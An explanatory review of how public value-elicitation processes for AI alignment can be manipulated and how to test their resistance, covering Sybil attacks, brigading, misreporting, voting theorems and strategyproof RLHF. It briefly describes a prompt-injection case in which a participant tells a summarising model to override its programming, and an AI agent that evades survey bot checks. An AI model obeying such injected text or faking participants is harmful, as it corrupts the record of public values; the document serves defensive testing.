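# Testing how well value elicitation processes resist manipulation and strategic participants

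## Value elicitation and the ways it can be manipulated

Value elicitation means asking people, by survey, comparison, vote or interview, what they value, so that their answers can guide how a system behaves. Developers of AI chatbots use it for questions that have no technical answer. For example, a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can produce many replies to a question about abortion, and its training has to favour some of them. In recent years several companies and research groups have asked members of the public about such choices. The more weight the answers carry, the more reason campaigners, companies and governments have to influence them. Developers therefore need to know which ways of asking and counting are hard for an organised minority to manipulate, and whether structured interviews or comparisons of pairs resist this better than open votes.

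The usual reason given for asking the public is legitimacy. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), its report on a survey of about 1,000 people, starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, also presents public feedback as a way to keep humanity in control of AI. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, says designers may also expect better results from many people's values than from their own, or may simply prefer to hand the ethics to somebody else.

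In a study of 500 Americans, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked how a chatbot should reply to a user who says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* divides the alignment process into three stages: the developer elicits values, reconciles them into an alignment target (the combined result, in a form that can steer training), and trains a model on that target.

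### From public input to a trained model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) took one process through all the stages and produced what they believe is the first language model trained on principles from the public. The team came from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey firm's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

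The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles, and required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful entries and statements they judged irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way of doing so.

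To combine the votes, the team sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted and ranked the statements with a bridging rule, which rewards support from people who usually disagree. The team kept the top statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. Researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model then used these instructions to judge pairs of answers, and the team trained the chatbot on those judgments.

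Huang and colleagues also trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes and did about equally well in language and mathematics. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, but the comparison suggests that changing the list of principles changes the model's behaviour, which gives people a reason to manipulate the list.

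### Four ways of asking

In statement voting, as on Polis, participants both write the statements and vote on them. This brings in ideas the organisers did not have, and it lets any participant put a message in front of the other voters. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the winning statements are often too vague to guide a model, and give the example "The AI should always do the right thing".

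In a structured interview, a chatbot asks each participant what they pay attention to when making a certain kind of choice. It then drafts a values card, a short description of those points that the participant can edit. Klingefjord and colleagues link the cards into a moral graph by asking participants which of two values is wiser in a given context.

To produce an AI-mediated group statement, a language model reads what several people have written and drafts a text meant to represent them all. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives an example in which a model must write a consensus statement from five people's answers on whether Scotland should leave the UK.

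The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well on it. The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true reward, apart from noise. When the people choosing hold different values, fitting the reward model amounts to a vote whose rules nobody openly chose.

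The standard way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item has a hidden strength *p*, and the chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Suppose reply A to the girl's question offers to help her think the decision through, and reply B urges her to talk to her pastor. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, a judge prefers A with probability 3/(3+1), or 75 percent. When 75 of 100 judges choose A, developers infer that A is three times as strong as B. In reward models, the reward is usually the logarithm of the strength, so A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

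Training can then enlarge that lead. It pushes the chatbot towards high reward, while a penalty with weight τ keeps it close to the model it started from. The exact solution in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) implies that training multiplies the odds of A against B by e raised to the reward gap divided by τ. If the starting model gave both replies equally often, the trained model gives A three times as often as B when τ is 1. When τ is 0.5, it gives A nine times as often, so a 75 percent majority among the judges becomes 90 percent of the replies. A group that slightly shifts the judgments may therefore have a much larger effect on the chatbot's replies.

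### Where manipulation enters

Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's aggregated values so that the outcome suits the actor better. Moral philosophers tend to reserve the word for devious influence on another person, and social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, reserve it for tactical voting. Baum's definition covers both, as well as many actions nobody would object to. Capture is narrower and happens when a minority gets an elicitation process to output the minority's preferred values instead of those that honest participation would have produced.

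Three variables determine what a process reports as society's values: who counts (standing), how the organisers find out what each person values (measurement), and how they combine the answers (aggregation). Baum also separates design (how the developer builds these choices into the system) from implementation (what happens when the system is used). The main attacks on AI elicitation fit into this grid roughly as follows.

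| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Recruiting a sample that leans one way | Brigading; Sybil attacks |
| Measurement | Loaded questions; an interviewing model that steers | Strategic misreporting; persuasion |
| Aggregation | Picking the rule that gives the preferred result | Empty in Baum's version |

Brigading is when many people or accounts coordinate to push one result. If the abortion process is open to all, a church network or an abortion-rights group can send its members the link with a list of statements to vote up. The members may all be real and sincere, but the result is still distorted because of who turned up. Baum counts efforts to raise or lower turnout as manipulations of standing, but accepts that some, such as helping people to vote, are arguably good.

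In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part under many false identities. In the earlier example, 75 judges preferred reply A and 25 preferred B. One person with 50 accounts who always picks B would bring the tally to 75 against 75 and erase A's lead in the Bradley–Terry scores. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues note that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands at a faculty meeting. Recruiting a panel, as the Collective Constitutional AI team did, stops crowds from signing themselves up, but the organisers then depend on the survey firm to know who its panellists are.

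Strategic misreporting occurs when a real participant gives untrue answers to get a result that he or she prefers. It requires no accomplices or false identities. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a reply deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest answer would produce an average of 5, but answering 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the evaluator's preferred 3. If the organisers use the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying. The median is therefore strategyproof in this setting. The risk of misreporting grows when participants know how their answers are combined. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats people who label training data as strategic agents once they understand how developers combine their labels.

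Persuasion can change what people think before they report it. A resourceful outsider could bribe RLHF labellers, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out, or influence them indirectly by changing the political climate. When people are asked to describe their values in free text, they often give slogans. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a phrase such as "Family Values" may signal group loyalty or stand for a worked-out view about child welfare. If any text can enter the alignment target, lobbyists can easily influence it.

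Whoever asks the questions can also steer the answers. OpenAI concedes that the prompts its staff selected in advance shaped the feedback they received. Participants in that survey ranked four replies to each prompt and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, warn that these criteria may have anchored people's responses. An interviewing chatbot has more room to steer than a fixed form because it chooses each question based on the last answer and also drafts the summary. Baum's definition fits this case badly because it presupposes somebody who acts and benefits, whereas a model with an unnoticed bias can distort the result of the abortion process without anyone intending it. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks has reason to test for both deliberate manipulation and unintended distortion.

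The designer's choice of aggregation rule can determine the outcome even when every participant is honest. Conitzer and colleagues construct a case with 23 voters and three options in which three rules produce three different winners. C wins under Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts. B wins under ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities and drops the weakest when they form a cycle. All three rules have respectable defenders, so a designer who has seen the rankings could choose the outcome and still give a principled reason for the rule. Baum describes this danger as selecting an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason.

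One cell in the table is empty because Baum treats any tampering with the count, such as hacking it, as a change to the design. This convention is harder to apply when an AI writes the group statement. In the Scottish example from *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, one of the five participants answers by telling the model to override its programming and explain why leaving the UK is beneficial. This is a prompt-injection attack, in which text submitted as data works as an instruction. The participant uses only the ordinary answer box but may change how the model combines the other four answers.

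### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Persuasion is harder to judge than the 50 fake accounts, which few people would defend. For example, a month before the abortion process opens, a campaign might publish true stories by women who regret their abortions and none by women who don't. Some future participants might change their minds as a result, and then answer every question honestly. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls separating manipulation from persuasion and other forms of power "both important and difficult".

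Philosophers have tried three main definitions of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) finds clear cases that each one gets wrong. The first defines it as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden. This leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which their targets notice, but widening the definition to all non-rational influence would count graphic warnings about smoking as manipulation. The second defines it as trickery that leads the target into a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, which covers gaslighting but leaves out peer pressure. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out lies that put no pressure on anyone. The campaign with its true stories hides nothing and threatens nobody. It counts as trickery if its one-sided selection of facts distorts people's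 attention, and the entry allows that such selection alone might be manipulative.

An organiser who sees opinion on the abortion question move by ten points during a consultation cannot tell from that number whether participants learned something or were manipulated. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and is open about its goals, from manipulation, which circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who rated a belief from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or read information cards, and then rated the belief again. They call the change in belief "persuasive efficacy" because it may come from fair arguments as well as manipulative ones. They counted the model's manipulative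 tactics separately and found that frequent use did not consistently predict success.

Baum's definition counts both the campaign and a course in ethics as manipulations, since both change the values that a process will later measure. The remaining problem is to separate good manipulations from bad ones. Baum argues that letting the public decide, which would be the democratic answer, is circular because the public's aggregated values depend on which influences the organisers allowed. In the example, people won over by the campaign would help vote on whether it was fair.

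Baum suggests three other possible standards. The first is existing law, where a legitimate process made it. The second is whether the act improves or worsens the process's specification of standing, measurement or aggregation, as women's suffrage improved it. This test has a gap, because if standing belongs to all living adults, killing one's opponents counts as neutral, since the dead no longer have standing. The third is an ethical theory that does not depend on anyone's vote.

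The argument is sound as far as it goes, though a developer could partly address it by using an earlier vote, held before anybody had a stake in the abortion question, to set the rules for campaigning. Somebody would still have had to decide who could take part in that vote and on what terms. The definition of capture has the same difficulty, because it compares a result with what honest participation would have produced. To measure capture, organisers have to say in advance which influences they regard as honest. Almost everyone will agree with them about fake accounts, but many will disagree about a campaign of true but one-sided stories.

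## How resistance to manipulation is tested and scored

Once organisers have decided which influences count as honest, they can attack their own process and see how much the result changes. Most of the methods come from computer security and from research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Sellers try to fool these programs with fake ratings.

### What a test needs

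A tester starts by writing a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For the abortion consultation, the threat model might describe a campaign group that wants the chatbot to recommend a pastor, knows how the organisers count votes and can run 50 accounts for a month.

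The attacker's aim determines what to measure. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) separates targeted attacks, which promote or demote a chosen item, from untargeted attacks, which make the whole system less accurate. A tester who tracks only the chosen item would miss a group that just wanted to make a consultation's results useless.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and to adapt the attack to each defence. If the organisers delete accounts that vote identically, for instance, the tester should make the fake accounts disagree on unimportant questions. Testing with random answers is a poor substitute, because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail. If one random input in a billion does so, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding one.

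The tester also has to know how much the result moves when nobody attacks it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that about 27,000 ordinary votes moved their target model by only one rank, which gave them a baseline for their attacks. Small consultations are noisier. If the public splits 55 to 45 in favour of reply A, a random sample of 100 people will give reply B a majority about 13 percent of the time.

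Attack size also needs a clear definition. Research on recommender systems, such as *Chiron* (2016), usually counts fake profiles as a percentage of the original users. By that convention, adding 90 fake profiles to 90 honest users is a 100 percent attack, although the fake profiles make up half of the participants.

Defences also burden honest participants, and a test should report that burden alongside the protection. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied Community Notes, where X users rate short corrections to misleading posts. They point out that stricter identity checks would shut out some legitimate contributors and waiting for more ratings would delay good corrections.

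### The main measures

Suppose 90 honest people rate a reply from 0 to 10: 30 give it a 5, 30 give it a 6 and 30 give it a 7. The mean and the median are both 6. Ten attackers then rate it 0. The ratings still add up to 540, but there are now 100 of them, so the mean falls to 5.4. The median stays at 6, because the two middle ratings are still sixes.

The simplest measure is the shift in the result for a given share of attackers. If attackers make up a share *ε* of all participants and each gives the rating *a*, and the honest mean is *m*, then

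$$\text{shift in the mean} = \varepsilon\,(a - m)$$

Here the mean shifts by 0.1 × (0 − 6), or −0.6, and each further percentage point of attackers lowers it by another 0.06. The median does not move until attackers make up a quarter of the participants, and then it drops quickly.

Manipulation cost is the smallest number of votes, accounts or other resources needed to change the result in a chosen way. Lowering the mean to 5 takes 18 attackers, and lowering the median to 5 takes 31. Moving the median by one point therefore takes less than twice as many attackers as moving the mean, even though ten attackers had no effect on the median.

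| Attackers rating 0 | Mean | Median, if honest ratings are 5, 6 and 7 | Median, if honest ratings are 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 5.0 | 6 | 2 |
| 31 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 91 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, 45 honest people give the reply a 2 and 45 give it a 10. The mean and median again start at 6, but a single attacker pulls the median down to 2, while the mean barely changes. Opinion on abortion may well divide this way. A resistance score therefore depends on both the rule and the pattern of honest opinion, so a tester should try several patterns.

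Statisticians also use the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that makes a result useless. *Deepest Voting* (2021) applies it to elections and gives 1/2 for the median and 1/*n* for the mean of *n* ratings, since one rating could move the mean any distance if the scale had no limits. A scale from 0 to 10 limits that movement, so testers have to define failure. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) defines it as a shift in the result of at least a distance *δ*, and measures the share of corrupted votes that causes it. If *δ* is one point, the mean in the first example fails when attackers make up 17 percent of participants, and the median fails at 26 percent.

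However, the median ignores extreme ratings even when they are sincere, as those of the ten people who rated the reply 0 might have been. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, count it as a virtue that changes at the extremes of opinion don't affect the decision. They prove that the median is the only efficient rule that meets this condition and a second one about majorities. The proof assumes that each person has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it.

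In a choice between two options, the number of votes needed to change the result depends on the margin. If reply A leads by 55 votes to 45, eleven added votes give B a 56 to 55 win. A campaign that can persuade or bribe existing voters needs only six, because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B. A different counting rule won't help much. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) proves that, among rules under which each option wins in half of all possible combinations of votes, simple majority is the most resilient to an adversary who changes votes. The organisers' remaining protection is to control who takes part.

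The number of fake respondents needed to manipulate an opinion poll depends on what counts as success. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. It would have taken 10 to 52 fake respondents to change which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

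Published estimates of the effort needed to manipulate a process are often only upper limits. For some voting rules, no known method quickly finds the smallest successful attack in every case, so testers use the best attack they can find. Selvam and colleagues did this for their Manipulation Resistance Score, which counts the added ratings needed to get a note displayed, and they acknowledge that the true minimum may be lower. A failed attack with ten accounts doesn't prove that ten are too few, because the tester may have missed a better strategy.

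If the organisers try to remove attackers, the detection rate (the share of attackers they catch) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest people they wrongly flag) also matter. Suppose a filter removes 80 percent of attackers and 5 percent of honest people. If 100 of 1,000 participants are attackers, it removes 80 attackers and 45 honest people. If only ten are attackers, it removes eight attackers and about 50 honest people, so most of the people it removes are honest.

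Small attacks are also harder to detect. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) describes a filter for film ratings that missed attacks smaller than 1 percent of users. The paper's explanation is that such attacks hardly affect the target film. That may be true for films, but ten fake respondents, about 0.6 percent of an average sample, would have changed the leader in Westwood's closest poll.

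According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), filters that look for AI-written text are unreliable even on long texts, and survey answers are usually short. Some respondents use a language model only to improve their own writing, so a filter that correctly spots AI text may still throw out a sincere opinion.

### Comparing different formats

Suppose a test finds that 11 fake participants can flip a vote, while 40 are needed to change the top value in a moral graph. The graph would count as almost four times as hard to capture only if the attackers had the same resources in both tests and achieved the same thing.

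Attacks that use the same number of participants can take very different amounts of effort. If a rating takes ten seconds and an interview takes 15 minutes, one person can submit 360 ratings in an hour but complete only four interviews. An attacker who automates the interviews, however, may need very little extra effort. Westwood built an AI agent that kept up a consistent persona through whole surveys and passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that survey firms use to catch bots and careless people.

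A fixed budget also pays for fewer honest participants when the format is long. An organiser who can pay for 250 hours of participants' time can run 5,000 three-minute surveys or 1,000 fifteen-minute interviews. Ten fake participants would make up about 0.2 percent of the survey group and 1 percent of the interview group.

Money is a more useful common unit than votes. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) study attacks on systems such as fraud detectors and propose measuring both what an attack costs and what the attacker gains. The defender does not need to know the exact cost, only a lower bound on it. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings on Community Notes cost $30.50, including $30 for a month of phone service for ten accounts.

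Raising the price of an attack helps only if the new price is more than attackers can or will pay. A campaign that would pay $30 to change how a chatbot answers millions of people would probably also pay $300. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that a system that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Differences in what attackers know can reverse how formats rank on resistance to manipulation. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically as one voter in a group of 5 to 21, under eight voting rules. The networks saw only partial information, such as which option would win each head-to-head contest. They gained little under instant runoff, but a voter who knew every ballot could gain more by manipulating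 instant runoff than some of the other rules. If a tester gave the attacker full knowledge under one format and partial knowledge under another, the comparison would mostly reflect that difference in knowledge.

An attacker's success is harder to compare across formats than the attacker's resources. An attacker may want to lift one reply by three places in a ranking, insert or soften a sentence in a group statement, or make one value count as wiser than another in a moral graph. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) shows that this problem exists even within one format. A rise in an item's predicted rating shows that the attack pushed in the right direction, but not how powerful it was, so the paper divides the rise by the largest one possible. In the example with 90 honest ratings, the mean fell by 0.6 out of a possible 6 points,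 or 10 percent. For a paragraph of text, there is no obvious equivalent of the largest possible change.

When an elicitation process produces a list of principles, a small attack may replace one entry or all of them. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) examines rules that use voters' approvals to choose a fixed number of winners. Under some of these rules, a minimal change to the votes can replace at most one winner, while under others it can replace the entire set, a difference that an average shift would hide.

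For group statements, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes adding near-copies and paraphrases of existing contributions and measuring how much the record of who contributed what changes. This is a useful check on whether an attacker can make one opinion look like many, but it would not show whether the meaning of the statement had changed.

A fairer test would compare models trained on each format's results. The testers could give each format the same population and the same attack budget, train a model on each result with and without the attack, and compare how often the attack changes the models' replies to the girl's question. Huang and colleagues' two models, which differed only in their principles, show that such a comparison is feasible. It would be expensive, and the scores would reflect quirks of training as well as the format's resistance, but success would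 mean the same thing for every format.

### Why satisfaction does not measure resistance

Organisers often report that participants liked a process or felt represented by it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind. In one experiment with an AI mediator, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers matter for legitimacy because people are more likely to accept a process they found fair. But people can only report pressure that they notice. In the rating example, none of the 90 honest participants could have known that the mean should have been 6 rather than 5.4. Attackers who filled in a satisfaction survey would have raised its score, because they would have been pleased with the process.

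Participants' satisfaction can also change while their influence stays the same. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI posted arguments against the emerging majority view, which improved satisfaction and the atmosphere. The seniors' preferences still prevailed in 80 percent of decisions across all conditions, including the groups without AI. The experiment did not involve an attack, but it shows why a satisfaction score cannot replace a measure of who determined the result. The same objection applies to the moral graph's satisfaction survey.

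### Simulations, experiments and field records

Simulations isolate the effect of an attack most clearly, because the tester can run the same votes with and without the attackers. But the results depend on assumptions about how everyone else behaves. Selvam and colleagues, for example, held the honest ratings fixed. On the real platform, a note that attackers had made visible would attract more ratings, and some of those might cause it to be hidden again.

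Experiments with real people can show whether persuasion or a leading question changes answers, whereas simulations rely on assumptions about this. The experiments usually cover only one step of an attack, and in *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood claimed too much from such a step. They accept that an AI agent can complete a survey once somebody gives it the link, but say he did not show that it could join a commercial survey panel, build up a credible history there and take part repeatedly without detection. One of them works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing a survey and infiltrating a panel is sound. Westwood himself notes that attackers would need accounts and that the panels would have to select them.

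Field records, such as the logs of a real consultation, show what attackers try. They leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and they include no honest version of the same consultation for comparison. Westwood cites an estimate by Research Defender, a firm that checks survey data, that 31 percent of raw survey responses are fraudulent. Most people who cheat on surveys for the payment have no reason to favour one answer, so this figure gives little idea of how many are trying to change the result. Organisers could learn more by planting a known number of fake participants in a real consultation, counting how many get through the checks, and removing their answers before publishing the result.

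## What theorems say about strategic participants

A failed attack leaves open whether a cleverer participant would have succeeded, but a proof can settle this because it covers every possible lie. The central proofs about participants who misreport their own preferences date from the 1970s, and they rule out any general guarantee of honesty.

### Why honesty cannot always pay

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and no single person always decides the result, the rule is not strategyproof, meaning that in some situation a voter can get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking.

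Suppose five people rank four replies to the girl's question about abortion. Reply A helps her think the decision through, B urges her to talk to her pastor, C lists clinics and D declines to answer. Three people rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. The organisers use Borda count, which here gives a reply 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. A wins 13 points to 12. But if one of B's supporters reports B, C, D, A, A loses two points and B wins 12 to 11.

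A's supporters can retaliate by moving B to the bottom of their own rankings. If all five people put the reply they see as the main rival last, C wins with 10 points to A's 9, although everyone's true ranking placed it third. Borda himself seems to have recognised that voters could manipulate his rule, according to *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010).

Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies his result to AI systems that learn from several people. If honesty is always a participant's best choice, the rule must be a lottery over procedures that either allow only two results or let one person choose from a fixed menu. The simplest example is random dictatorship, where the organisers pick one participant at random and adopt that person's favourite. In the vote above, A would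 win with 60 percent probability and B with 40 percent. Nobody gains by lying, because an answer matters only if the person who gave it is picked. But an option that everyone ranks second can never win.

Lying becomes less attractive when answers have personal consequences. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote with three voters and three options, in which each person names one option and chance breaks ties. If one of the other voters backs a person's second choice and the other backs their third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie. Voting for the second choice makes it win outright, which is better for the person if they value it above the average of the three. This holds for a third of all possible preferences. If voters also have to live with the option they voted for, and care about that as much as about the group's result, the share falls to a ninth. A developer might copy the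 idea by giving each participant a chatbot that follows their stated values for a while, but this would hardly deter a campaigner who wants to change what millions of other people read.

Both theorems assume that people may hold any ranking. If everyone wants a result close to their own point on a single scale, the median is strategyproof, as it was for ratings. Opinions about a chatbot's replies seldom fit on one scale, so a developer would need a version of the median that works in many dimensions.

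### One dishonest labeller

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who compare replies for RLHF and want to influence the resulting chatbot. The paper describes each reply by numerical features, such as how formal it is. Each labeller gives every feature a weight and values a reply at the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants to maximise the average value across labellers, which economists call social welfare.

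They examine two methods that other researchers designed for labellers who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeller's weights separately and maximises the total value, while treating uncertain estimates with some caution. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the value to the least satisfied labeller. Neither is strategyproof, and under Pessimistic Social Welfare one labeller who lies can eliminate almost all the welfare. The numbers below adapt the example in the proof to ten labellers.

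| | Helps her think | Mentions her pastor | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

Nine labellers give weight 1 to helping her think and ignore everything else. The tenth cares only about mentioning the pastor, also with weight 1. If everyone is honest, reply A has a total value of 90 and reply B has 0.1. Now the tenth labeller pretends to care only about formal tone, with a weight of 9. B's apparent value rises to 90.9, so the chatbot learns to give reply B. The tenth labeller gets the mention of the pastor, and the true total value falls from 90 to 0.1.

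Labellers never state their weights, so a liar has to exaggerate them through choices between pairs of replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who gives tone a weight of 1 picks a reply that is one unit more formal 73 percent of the time, while someone with a weight of 9 picks it almost every time. A labeller can therefore pretend to care much more about formality by consistently picking the more formal reply.

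This lie works only because the method allows a weight nine times as large as anyone else's. A developer could prevent it by capping every weight at 1, although smaller lies could still benefit the liar. The proof is also about a research method that estimates each person's weights, not standard RLHF, which pools everyone's answers.

In a second result, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, which is 10 percent with ten labellers and 0.1 percent with 1,000. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared reply has a total value of 9.9, but random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, with a total value of 1. Limiting the choice to two replies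 fixed in advance would also remove the reason to lie, but the shared reply might not be one of them.

Random dictatorship may do better with real opinions than in this example. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, but finds that the loss was limited for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The worst case requires a small group that cares intensely about something nearly everyone else mildly opposes, and that pattern did not arise in these data. Still, some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot replies would have been better off with a chatbot that chose replies at random than with one governed by random dictatorship. The same was true under standard RLHF and under the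 policy with the highest total welfare.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/*k* limit by adding assumptions about what people value and what the chatbot can do. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeller's answers with the Bradley–Terry model. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs.
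2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the answers leave plausible. The range narrows as the labeller answers more questions.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Because the individual weights are uncertain, this produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score every way the chatbot could behave by its value under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

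In the example with ten labellers, the median weight is 1 for helping her think and 0 for the pastor and for tone, whether or not the tenth labeller lies. Reply A wins either way. If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a labeller's best choice. Because it has to estimate them, a small incentive to lie remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

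$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{lost welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor *κ* is large when a labeller's questions give little information about some of the ways the chatbot could behave, and *κ\** covers only the best behaviour. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller halves the possible gain from lying. Adding labellers shrinks the first part of the welfare loss but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must answer four times as many questions to keep the second part constant.

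The welfare bound is too loose to guarantee anything for a consultation like Collective Constitutional AI, where about 1,000 people cast about 40 votes each. If those votes were comparisons of replies with 15 features, the second part of the bound would be about 600 even with *κ\** set to 1. If all weights and features lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 30. The algorithm might do much better than its bound, but the paper's main text reports no experiments.

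The guarantee of honesty also requires that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. Suppose it can only give a balanced reply, with 0.5 units of warmth and 0.5 of detail, or a warm one, with 0.75 of warmth and no detail. Ana gives warmth a weight of 3 and detail a weight of 1, Ben gives them 1 and 2, and Cleo gives them 1 and 0. The median weight is 1 for both features, so the balanced reply wins with a score of 1, against 0.75 for the warm one. Ana prefers the warm reply, and she can get it by reporting a weight of 0 for detail, which lowers the median for detail to 0. The total value to the three then falls from 4 to 3.75. If the chatbot could be warm and detailed at once, Ana would have no reason to lie. Real replies often involve such trade-offs, for example between brevity and completeness.

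Another assumption is that each person's values are a weighted sum of known features. Representing the values of someone who wants the pastor mentioned only to religious users requires a separate feature for that combination. A developer can add such features, but each one raises *d* and weakens both bounds.

A more serious problem is that the welfare proof treats the median weight as close to the average when there are many labellers, which is true if opinion is symmetric. Suppose 90 percent of people slightly dislike mentions of a pastor, with a weight of −0.1, and 10 percent value them highly, with a weight of 9. The average is 0.81 and the median is −0.1, however many people the developer asks. The algorithm would remove the pastor, although mentioning him would produce more welfare. These weights meet the proof's stated conditions, so its claim that the algorithm approaches the best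 policy needs symmetry as an extra assumption.

Finally, the guarantee only covers a labeller who acts alone. Suppose Ana badly wants the chatbot to mention religion and mildly dislikes mentions of clinics, Ben badly wants it to mention clinics and mildly dislikes mentions of religion, and Cleo strongly dislikes both. If all three are honest, the medians exclude both topics. But Ana and Ben can agree that she will claim to like mentions of clinics and he will claim to like mentions of religion. The chatbot then mentions both topics, and Ana and Ben each gain more than they lose. Organised groups are well placed to make such trades.

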